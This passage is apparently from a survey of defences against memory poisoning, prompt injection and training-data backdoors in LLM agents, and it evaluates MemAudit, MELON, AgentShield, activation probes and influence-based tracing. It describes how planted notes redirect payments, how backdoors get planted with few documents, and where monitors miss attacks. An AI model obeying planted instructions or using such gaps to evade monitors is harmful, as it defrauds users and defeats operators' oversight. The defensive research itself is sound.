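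For dormant instructions, Gao and colleagues measure the difference between a note's influence in the triggering situation and its influence in an ordinary one. The average difference was 0.242. Someone who knew the trigger could use this measure to find the note before it did harm. An operator who doesn't know the trigger could run a list of sensitive tasks in a sandbox, such as paying a supplier or sharing a file, with and without the agent's memory. A difference between the two runs would show the operator which tasks to investigate, but it wouldn't prove an attack, because memory is supposed to change how the agent works.

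When Gao and colleagues removed the entries they had planted, 96% of the harmful responses became correct for single entries, 89% for split entries and 92% for dormant instructions. Finding out which entries to remove is harder for an operator.

### Working back from a harmful act with MemAudit

An investigator with complete logs can sometimes trace an instruction to its source by matching its text. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes its own workspace. The audit traces the command from the tool call to a note the agent had retrieved, then to the session that saved the note and the outside text behind it. The attacker had presented the command as a maintenance rule, and the agent had mistaken it for a user preference. This method works well for a distinctive command but less well for a false fact that the system has reworded several times.

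Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose a method that doesn't require matching text. It gives each note two scores, one for its effect on the harmful act and one for its disagreement with other notes. The influence score comes from a replay test:

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here q is the request that led to the harm, y is the agent's original output, and y₋ₘ is its output when the system repeats the retrieval and the task without note m. The function h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A note therefore scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm.

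The inconsistency score depends on the rest of the memory:

inconsistency(m) = Σₙ w(m, n) · sim(m, n)

The sum covers the notes n that are close to m in meaning. The similarity between m and n is sim(m, n), and w(m, n) is how strongly they contradict each other, as scored by a small language model trained to recognise contradictions. A note scores high if it disagrees with several notes on the same subject.

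After scaling both scores to a common range, the method combines them:

score(m) = α · influence(m) + (1 − α) · inconsistency(m)

Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6, which gives slightly more weight to influence. The full procedure is:

1. Run the attacked agent on a set of tasks and record every harmful event, including the request, the output and the retrieved notes.
2. For each event, remove one retrieved note at a time, run the task again and calculate the note's influence.
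3. Add up each note's influence over all the events.
4. Calculate the inconsistency score of every note in memory.
5. Combine the two scores and rank the notes.
6. Delete the highest-ranked notes.

The method deletes no notes until the ranking is complete, so one deletion can't affect the scores of other notes. Steps 1 and 2 need a safe copy of the agent and its tools, since replaying a real payment would repeat it.

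Each score compensates for a weakness in the other. Suppose the memory contains a planted note with a false invoice address and a genuine note with the right one. The notes contradict each other, so they get the same inconsistency score, which can't be used to identify the false one. But only the planted note causes the harmful act. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the planted note's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, and the genuine note's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

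Tan and colleagues tested the method against MINJA on two agents. One answered multiple-choice questions, and the planted records made it give the wrong label whenever a question contained a certain word. The other shopped on a simulated website, where planted records directed it to buy a particular product. These are the attack success rates before and after the audit:

| Agent and model | Before | After deleting random notes | Influence score only | Inconsistency score only | Both scores |
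|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Combining the two scores worked far better than using either one alone. Every method deleted the same number of notes, so the improvement came from better choices about which notes to delete.

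The zeros warrant caution. They occurred only at α = 0.6. With GPT-4o answering questions, the attack success rate after the audit was 34% at α = 0.4 and 29% at α = 0.8. Tan and colleagues don't describe a separate set of tasks for choosing α, so the value may fit these tests unusually well. The paper also gives two different results for DeepSeek answering questions when 20% of the notes were planted: 10% in the main results and 0% in another table.

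The question set may have been very small. The attack success rates before the audit and at different densities of planted notes are all multiples of 10%, which would fit a set of ten questions. With only ten questions, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, even though Tan and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs. The models are also older than those in *MemoryDojo*.

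### When planted notes become numerous

MemAudit stops working when planted notes make up a large enough share of the memory. For the question-answering agent, it reduced attack success to zero at shares of up to 20%, apart from the conflicting DeepSeek result. With a 25% share, attacks succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit, depending on the model, and with a 50% share, 90% to 100% of the time. For the shopping agent, the audit worked at 15% but not at 24%, where attacks succeeded 80% to 87% of the time, at least as often as in the main test before any audit.

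Both scores get worse as planted notes multiply. If there are two copies of the false invoice address, neither has any influence in the replay test, as with duplicates in a retrieval store. The inconsistency score then favours the attacker. Each copy contradicts only the genuine note, but the genuine note contradicts both copies:

| Note | Scaled influence | Scaled inconsistency | Combined score |
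|---|---|---|---|
| Planted address, first copy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Planted address, second copy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Genuine address | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow from the formulas if all three notes are equally similar. The method would delete the genuine address first. Tan and colleagues similarly describe the general problem that, beyond a certain density, the planted notes support one another and no longer look like exceptions. At that point, they suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning all of it.

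The density of planted notes among those an agent retrieves together is probably more important than their density in the whole memory. An attacker would rarely reach a threshold of about 20% across a large memory, but the agent retrieves only a few notes for each request. Five planted notes among 1,000 could therefore fill every search result for one subject, even though they are only 0.5% of the memory. Copying can also raise the density among retrieved notes without any further action by the attacker.

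### The missing measure of lost memories

MemAudit always produces a ranking, so it can delete harmless notes along with planted ones. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not report how many harmless notes the method removed or how well the agents performed on unrelated tasks afterwards. They included a condition with no planted notes, which could have shown how much harm a mistaken audit does, but reported only that attack success was zero, which was certain because the memory contained no attack.

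The paper argues that attack success on the question-answering task also measures usefulness, because it equals the error rate on the attacked questions. Its definition of harm doesn't fully support this, because it counts only the four false labels that the attack introduces. An agent that chose a wrong answer from the original options would count as safe. Even a true error rate on those questions would not show whether the agent had forgotten something about another subject.

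An operator can reduce the harm from mistakes by quarantining suspicious notes instead of deleting them. The system can then restore a note if the agent starts to fail at ordinary tasks or a person confirms that the note was genuine.

### Known cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented case in a widely used product is MemoryTrap, a method that Cisco researchers found for compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an interview with Help Net Security, Habler explains that attacker-controlled text could reach the persistent memory and other places whose contents the agent trusts as instructions. A single planted item could then affect later sessions, other users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). The researchers disclosed the method, and the weakness has since been fixed. They found it by attacking the product themselves, so the case shows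 that the attack was possible but not that a detector would have noticed it on a customer's machine.

Not all the evidence comes from research demonstrations. Yang and colleagues cite, as threat intelligence, a February 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender security team, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The name suggests a commercial motive, because an assistant that remembers a company as trustworthy may recommend it in later conversations. Yang and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Socket on malicious software packages that steal cryptocurrency.

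O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported in November that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most known examples came from researchers. The high success rates in this field therefore show how well attacks work in tests, not how often they happen. But a low count of known attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a biased recommendation or a changed address can look like an ordinary mistake, and a user who corrects it may never check whether a planted note caused it.

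## Detecting a hijacked agent from what it does

Tracing methods such as RAGOrigin and MemAudit start only after someone has noticed a wrong answer or a harmful act. An operator can get an alarm without waiting for a complaint by monitoring the agent itself. The main signals are the order of its tool calls, what it does when rerun without the user's request, the model's internal activations, and contact with decoys that no legitimate task needs.

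### Learning the usual order of tool calls

An agent that does the same kind of work every day tends to call its tools in a few regular patterns. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns these patterns from past sessions and raises an alarm when a new session breaks them. The detector needs a log of the tool calls in order, with their inputs and outputs. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record this without access to the model.

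Their main example is an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It calls one tool to look up symptom keywords and another to analyse the patient's description, then calls the tools of one or more departments. The detector works as follows:

1. Give each tool a level according to where it appears in past sessions. Here the keyword tool is on level 1, the analysis tool on level 2 and all the departments on level 3. Tools on the same level can come in any order.
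2. Split each past session into short units. A session that ends with both orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. Have a language model summarise similar units into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. Check whether each unit of a new session follows a known order and, if it does, whether it satisfies the rule.

An agent that calls a department before looking up the symptoms fails the check on order. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a known order but breaks the rule that the department must match the symptoms.

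Liu and colleagues tested the detector on this agent and on one that handles a company's purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it detected 96% of the abnormal sessions at the clinic and 93% of those in purchasing. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the sessions without the learned patterns, it detected only 78% and 76%. If the test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions per agent, which fits the published scores, the false-positive rates would be about 3% at the clinic and 7% in purchasing. With the smaller model Gemma 3, the false-positive rate at the clinic would be about 36%.

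The detector also did well at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. One attack made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. The detector caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, a detection rate of 94.3%. Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it does not measure false alarms.

Detection based on learned patterns suits agents with a fixed workflow. A general assistant constantly gets new kinds of requests, so a harmless session can follow an order of actions the detector has never seen. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity, that flagged 66.7% of harmless records.

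The invoice attack might not change the order of the agent's actions, since the agent opens an invoice, finds an address and sends an email either way. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) therefore also records where each value in a tool call came from. This record could show that the address came from a memory lookup instead of the company's supplier list.

### Why theft through memory can leave a trace

If the attacker's address exists only in the agent's memory, the agent has to read its memory before it can send anything to the attacker. Leong studied how far a monitor can rely on this. In the basic experiment, an agent reads a document containing a false rule about where to send emails and saves the rule to memory. In a later session, the user asks for an ordinary email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it to an address outside an approved list. The monitor receives only the names and order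 of the tool calls.

Leong represents a session as a graph whose nodes are memory writes, lookups, processing steps and outward actions. An arrow connects two nodes if one uses the output of the other. A successful attack is certain to leave a lookup in the log if

every path from the stored rule to the action contains at least one logged lookup.

If a single path avoids the logged lookups, an attack along that path may leave no such trace. Leong acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition and puts more weight on the measurements. A lookup preceded the theft in all 289 successful attacks described earlier, which covered 87 scenarios, four models, and theft by both email and document sharing. But none of the eight experiments had enough scenarios to show that exceptions occur at most 10% of the time, the target Leong had set in advance.

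The trace disappears when the surrounding software inserts memories automatically. Leong compared the two arrangements with GPT-4.1, using a classifier trained on earlier attacks:

| How the rule reaches the model | Successful attacks in 60 runs | Successful attacks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a memory tool | 39 | 39 |
| The software inserts it | 57 | 0 |

A follow-up experiment showed that agents still consult their memory when the information is already in their input, contrary to what Leong had thought. The false rule was always in the agent's input, and only the contents of the memory store varied. The agent fetched the rule in all 108 runs where the store also contained it, and in none of the 108 where it didn't. The result was the same on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The trace was missing in the earlier experiments because the memory tool had no rule to return. Agents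 may well leave the trace in a system that both inserts notes into their input and offers them through a tool.

Saving the rule to memory can also leave a trace. A check that flagged any session with a memory write before an email caught 24 of 28 successful attacks without a lookup, but it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. It caught none of 53 attacks in which neither the write nor the read went through a logged tool.

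### Harmless work with the same trace

Leong's classifier used 19 features of the tool log to separate successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one.) But the 2,520 runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of the features, and a table listing the usual outcome for each combination did just as well. Every run was an attack, so the data included no ordinary work.

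Leong tested the classifier on 4,160 harmless runs. In each, Leong gave one of 13 models a memory with zero, one, three or five harmless facts, such as meeting times and contact details, and asked it to email its team. Half of the runs required the agent to check its memory first, and the other half left this to the agent. The classifier wrongly flagged 57.6% of runs when the lookup was mandatory and 24.7% when it was optional. It flagged every run in which a lookup came before an email, and no others. These runs take the same steps as the attack, so no classifier that uses only the names and order of the calls can tell the two apart.

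The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually consulted their memory, and the classifier flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. It flagged none from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which wrote their emails without consulting memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the average because it never sent an email and so could not cause a false alarm.

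The false-positive rate also depends on the memory tool. When GPT-4.1 could search its memory by meaning instead of by the exact name of a fact, it looked something up before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions. An operator therefore has to measure the rate on the actual system and can't infer it from the model alone.

Some failed attacks also leave the trace. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fetched the false rule in all 20 of their attack runs but wrote only to the legitimate recipient. An alarm would have been useful, because the memory was compromised and another model might have obeyed the rule, but the operator could not have told it apart from the false alarms.

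Checking for external recipients perfectly separated attacks from harmless emails in the original data, but only because all the harmless emails went to internal addresses. Leong then gave two models harmless tasks that required them to write to a client, supplier or auditor. The check necessarily flagged all 129 emails they sent. Requiring both a lookup and an external recipient still flagged 58 of them, or 45%.

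An earlier version of the paper recommended using the lookup trace as a first filter, followed by the recipient check. The current version withdraws this recommendation and states that the trace "is not a deployable detector". Leong now describes the lookup as a precondition for the attack, not a sign of malice. At these rates, nearly all alarms would be false unless attacks were common. One appendix warns about the same false positives but still recommends running one classifier during the session and another afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal.

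Most of these results come from one author's test software and one kind of attack, so the exact rates may not apply to other software or attacks. Whether such attacks succeed also depends on the task. In another experiment, the software put a planted example at or near the top of the memory results in every run. GPT-4.1 followed it in all 60 runs where the user wanted a meeting follow-up and in none of the 60 where the user wanted a compliance report. A detector tested on only one of these tasks would have had either many successful attacks to find or none.

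### Running the agent again without the user's request

MELON, which the section on input-side defences introduced briefly, tests whether an action depends on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, argue that a successful injection weakens this dependence. In probabilities,

P(action | user's request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results)

In a harmless session, removing the request should make the agent's next action much less likely. MELON checks this at every step:

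1. Combine all the tool results so far into one text.
2. Give this text to the same model with a neutral task in place of the user's request, such as summarising the text and carrying out any instructions in it.
3. Save any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run.
4. Let the agent propose its real next action, and compare each tool call in it with all the saved ones.
5. Stop the agent before it acts if any two calls are too similar.

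To compare two calls c and h, MELON turns a short description of each into an embedding φ and calculates

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

MELON raises an alarm if the similarity between the tool calls in the real and masked runs is above 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the wording of the message may differ between runs. It saves the masked run's tool calls because that run has no user task to finish and may reach the hostile instruction several steps before the real run does.

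Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, using four standard ways of wording the attack. On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, down from 80.4% to 68.0%. Under the most effective wording, attack success fell from 51.0% to 1.0%, and the share of users' tasks completed fell from 54.1% to 32.9%. Part of this loss is inevitable because MELON ends the session when it raises an alarm.

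The false-positive rate of 9.28% comes from nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these real risks rather than errors, because nobody had verified the instructions. That is reasonable if strangers can edit the page, but if the user wrote the list, the agent would be stopping for no good reason.

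MELON can't detect harm that doesn't involve a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed, and in nearly three-quarters of them the agent did what the attacker wanted through its written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with many neutral tasks. If n masked runs give independent results, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless action is at most

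exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where μ is the expected similarity between the real and masked actions, and θ is the alarm threshold for the average over all n runs. A similar bound covers missed attacks. With n = 100, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00034 (the paper prints 0.00018). But the masked runs all use the same model and the same hostile text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A hundred extra runs per step would also be very expensive. The main experiments used only one neutral task, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in 76% of cases.

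Masking the user's request can also miss dormant instructions, such as a hostile note in the agent's memory about outgoing invoices. If the memory software puts its notes in the same message as the request, masking would remove the note too. Even if the note arrived as a tool result, it might not produce a tool call in a masked run with no invoice to send.

### Reading the model's activations

With access to the model's internals, an operator can look for signs of a hijacking before the agent acts. TaskTracker, a detector of this kind, compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text. A small classifier, known as a probe, scores the change. In its simplest form,

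score = σ(w · (h₁ − h₀) + b)

Here h₀ is the list of activations after the model has read the user's request, and h₁ is the list after it has also read the outside text. Training on examples with and without injected instructions sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The method assumes that an injected instruction gives the model a new task and shifts the activations in a recognisable direction, whereas ordinary information leaves the task unchanged.

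Attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input, are another internal signal. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes a detector that uses them to build a graph of which inputs influenced which decisions. It detected attacks through tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%. (Average precision summarises, over all possible thresholds, the share of alarms that are real.)

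Detectors based on internal representations don't need a log of memory lookups. Leong notes that they therefore avoid a limitation of tool-log monitors, which can't detect silently inserted memories. Like gradient-based tracing, though, they require access to the model's internals. Zhu and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because most agents use commercial models. A probe also has to be retrained for each new model, because the same activations may mean something different in it.

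A probe that detects changes of task could miss a planted fact. If an attacker plants a note that a supplier has moved, the agent's task is still to send the invoice, and only the address is different. RevPRAG, the activation-based detector for retrieval systems, is closer to what this case requires because it is designed to detect answers based on planted texts.

### Decoys, fake credentials and approved values

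Security teams have long set up fake files, passwords and servers that only an intruder would have reason to touch. AgentShield, the system that Rassul and Rashid present, brings this idea into an agent's own tools. It checks every tool call in three ways before the call runs:

- **Decoy tools:** The agent's tool list includes three fake tools whose names suggest data theft or administrator access. A call to one of them returns only an error message and raises an alarm. The names have to be blatant, so that an agent doing ordinary work would never choose these tools.
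- **Fake credentials:** The agent's environment contains five invented secrets, including a password and an access key. An alarm follows if one of them appears in an outgoing tool call.
- **Approved values:** The operator lists the permitted account numbers, email domains and web addresses, and any other value raises an alarm.

The checks take less than 50 milliseconds per call and need no extra model run. They also don't depend on the text of the attack, which is an advantage over the classifiers that failed in Kurdish and Arabic. Rassul and Rashid cite two earlier examples of decoys for agents: CHeaT, which places traps in a computer network to catch hostile agents, and a prototype with decoy tools from the security company CyberArk.

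In the main test, Rassul and Rashid ran 128 attacks in each of AgentDojo's four environments, or 512 runs per model. AgentShield raised an alarm in 35.6% of runs on GPT-4o-mini, 36.5% on GPT-5-mini, and 25.8% on both Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. These figures include attacks the model ignored. Among the attacks Rassul and Rashid counted as successful, AgentShield detected 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. They considered the successes on the other two models too few to calculate a rate.

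AgentShield raised no alarms in 485 harmless runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. Rassul and Rashid calculate from this that the false-positive rate is at most 0.79%. But the runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, and counting each task once raises the limit to about 3.8%. The result also depends on a list of approved values that covered everything these tasks needed. If a company's agent often writes to new clients, the list would cause false alarms, as did the recipient check that flagged all 129 legitimate emails in Leong's test.

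Most alarms came from the check of approved values, not from the decoy tools. The check fired 120 times on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15 calls to decoy tools. The figures were 127 and 59 on GPT-5-mini, and 105 and 0 on Llama 3.3. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a well-maintained list of approved values than for decoys.

In the invoice case, the agent would use its normal email tool and wouldn't touch a decoy or a fake credential. Only the list of approved domains could stop the attack, and only if the attacker's address was outside those domains. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack passes all three checks if it uses ordinary tools and approved recipients.

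Decoy calls also provide training examples that nobody has to label by hand. Rassul and Rashid used them to train a classifier on 30 features of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it gathered data before changing anything. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.996 and flagged none of 525 harmless runs. When they trained it on the GPT models and tested it on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.990. But they evaluated it only on compromises that had already triggered a trap, so the scores don't show whether it can find the ones that AgentShield misses, where it would be most useful.

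### Attackers who know about the traps

Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks for an attacker who knows about AgentShield. Some assume only that a defence exists, others that the attacker knows the names of the decoy tools, and the rest that the attacker knows how all three checks work. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages:

| Model | Completed runs | Successful attacks | Detected |
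|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | none to detect |
| Llama 3.3 | 432 | 17 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 22 |

The seven missed attacks came from two gaps in the check of approved values, which Rassul and Rashid consider fixable. They emphasise that no attack escaped detection on the commercial models, but the evidence comes only from GPT-4o-mini, because no attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini. With 43 detections out of 43, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, or higher if repeated runs of the same attack tend to have the same result.

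The test was also easier than the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, because Rassul and Rashid fixed their attacks in advance. An attacker who knew exactly what the checks were could choose a goal that needs only approved tools and recipients.

Rassul and Rashid report that agents called decoy tools 87 times even though the attacks warned that these tools were traps. However, that total covers all 48 attacks, and one of the published examples asks the agent to run a decoy by name. In at least some of the calls, the agent may therefore have been obeying the attacker, and a real attacker would have no reason to ask for a decoy.

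### Two sets of success rates that don't match

The detection rates of 90.7% and 100% depend on which attacks count as successful, and Rassul and Rashid give conflicting figures for how many succeeded. The detection rates are based on 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 125 on GPT-5-mini, about 25% and 24% of the 512 runs on each model. But the paper's table of undefended success rates gives 10.0% and 0.0%, which would mean about 51 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and none on GPT-5-mini for AgentShield to detect.

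The paper defines an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as a transfer to the wrong account. It describes the 129 and 125 cases more loosely, as attacks in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions, and gives no rule for deciding whether an agent did so. An agent that began the attacker's task without completing it might count under the looser description but not the definition. This could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

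The AgentShield paper also doesn't state whether the system's own alarms helped decide which attacks counted as successful. If calling a decoy tool counted as a success, the detector would be certain to catch that attack, and the detection rate would be partly circular. The published numbers rule out the simplest version of this problem, in which alarms and successes are the same thing. GPT-5-mini had alarms in about 187 runs but only 125 successes, so an alarm was not enough for an attack to count as successful. GPT-4o-mini had 12 successes without an alarm, so an alarm was not necessary either. In the test with informed attackers, GPT-5-mini called decoys 52 times and had no successes, so a decoy call alone did not count as a success there, though the main test may have used a different rule.

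Another possibility is that the table of undefended rates contains a mistake. Its figures of 10.0% and 0.0% match the informed attackers' success rates on the same two models. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the rates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 differ between the two tests.

The alarm counts have a similar problem. AgentShield raised an alarm in about 182 runs on GPT-4o-mini, but the decoys and the check on approved values together fired only 135 times. The fake credentials would therefore have to account for at least the other 47, yet the paper reports that they never fired in the standard tests. The paper also reports that all three checks contributed on DeepSeek-V3.

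Rassul and Rashid have published their code and attack prompts, so other researchers could repeat the runs with one stated definition of success. The definition could change the detection rate considerably. If only 51 of the 129 attacks on GPT-4o-mini were complete successes, the detection rate for those 51 could be anywhere from 76% (39 of 51), if they included all 12 missed attacks, to 100%, if they included none. If no attacks on GPT-5-mini counted as successes, there would be no detection rate to report for that model.

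## Tracing bad behaviour to poisoned training examples

If a company has fine-tuned its model on transcripts that an attacker tampered with, the agent may send invoices to the wrong address even though its memory, history and retrieved documents are clean. The operator then has to find the training examples that caused this behaviour so that the company can remove them and retrain the model.

### How few documents are enough

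These examples can be a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into ordinary text. The documents taught the models a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

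Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. The quantity of clean text made almost no difference to the attack's success. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and never worked with 100.

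For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would then flag about 155,000 of them, along with any of the 250 poisoned documents it caught.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the invoice case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

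The figure of 250 may not apply to other attacks. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Influence scores

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused the bad behaviour is to remove it, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. This is the replay test applied to training, and it has the same problem with duplicates. If an attacker plants 250 documents, removing one leaves 249, which are probably still enough to cause the behaviour. Retraining a large model once for every example is also infeasible.

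An influence score estimates an example's effect without retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard formula, which comes from earlier work by Koh and Liang:

IF(z, b) = −[H⁻¹ ∇L(b)] · ∇L(z)

- z is a training example, and b is the bad output together with the request that led to it.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A low loss on b means that the model is likely to produce the bad output.
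- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number per weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to changes in the weights that would make the model much worse on the rest of the training data.
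- The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The score estimates how the loss on the bad output would change if training example z counted slightly more. A negative score means z makes the bad output more likely, so the examples with the lowest scores are the most suspect.

Here is an invented example with a model that has only two weights. The bad output is an email that sends an invoice to the attacker, and its gradient is (2, 1). H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹∇L(b) is (2/2, 1/1) = (1, 1). For a planted transcript with the gradient (3, 1), the influence score is −(1 × 3 + 1 × 1) = −4. The table also shows two simpler measures that leave out H:

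| Training example | Gradient | Influence score | Plain product with (2, 1) | Cosine similarity with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted transcript that sends an invoice to the attacker | (3, 1) | −4 | 7 | 0.99 |
| One-word reply about a meeting | (6, −4) | −2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Transcript that sends an invoice to the right address | (−2, −1) | 3 | −5 | −1.00 |

The influence score correctly ranks the planted transcript as the most likely cause of the bad behaviour. The plain product ranks the harmless reply first because the reply's gradient is so large. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the gradients, so it also ranks the transcript first.

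Both simpler measures are the basis of existing methods. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes TracInCP, which adds up plain products over several saved versions of the model, and GAS, which replaces the product with cosine similarity. These methods are popular because the Hessian is impractical for a language model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so any method that uses it has to approximate it.

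### Clustering and unlearning

An early alternative to scoring single examples was to test whole groups of them. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed this method for neural networks before the current work on language models. It starts from one known error by a classifier and treats all the training data as suspect. As Rose and colleagues describe it, the method then works by elimination:

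1. Divide the suspect examples into clusters with similar gradients.
2. Approximately unlearn each cluster, by adjusting the weights to undo its effect without retraining.
3. If the error remains after the model has unlearned a cluster, clear that cluster as harmless.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more clusters can be cleared.

Shan and colleagues report that an attacker had planted more than 98.4% of the examples the method flagged (its precision), and that the method flagged 96.8% of the planted examples (its recall). The method also withstood four countermeasures they designed against it.

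Later work found weaknesses in unlearning. Rose and colleagues study models that several organisations train together without sharing their data. They note that the results of approximate unlearning can differ greatly from those of retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. Even exact unlearning fails if two organisations' data contain copies of the same poison, because unlearning either organisation's data leaves the other copy in place. Clustering should reduce this problem by grouping the copies together, but if they end up in different clusters, the method could miss both.

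*UTrace* uses gradient similarity to identify the organisation that supplied the poisoned data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces poisoning to participants in another kind of joint training.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

Gradients over all the weights are expensive to compute for a language model, and a single example's effect is spread thinly across billions of numbers. RepT, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, present, compares the model's activations instead. For each training example, and for the bad output, it computes a signature from one layer of the model:

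signature(z) = [a(z), g(z)]

Here a(z) is the list of activations at the last token of the request, which serves as a summary of the request. The second part, g(z), is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, and it shows how those activations would have to change to make that answer more likely. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if none stands out. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the signature of the bad output.

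Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on mixtures of clean and planted examples. The planted examples contained harmful answers, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers, or a false fact. The precision figures below are for a list exactly as long as the number of planted examples, so precision and recall are the same:

| Planted examples | Share of the training set | Bad behaviour in held-out tests | RepT's precision and recall | Best other method |
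|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 99–100% | 97–99% | 24–29% |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 99–100% | 99.7–99.9% | 5–8% |
| Wrong chemical symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 80–87% | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Korea in place of Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 78–80% | 88–92% | 34–45% |

The six other methods all use gradients over the weights. On the backdoor, they did little better than picking examples at random, which would give 5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the clean and poisoned examples resemble each other. They also found that shorter answers have larger gradients, which can distort the results of any method that doesn't correct for gradient size.

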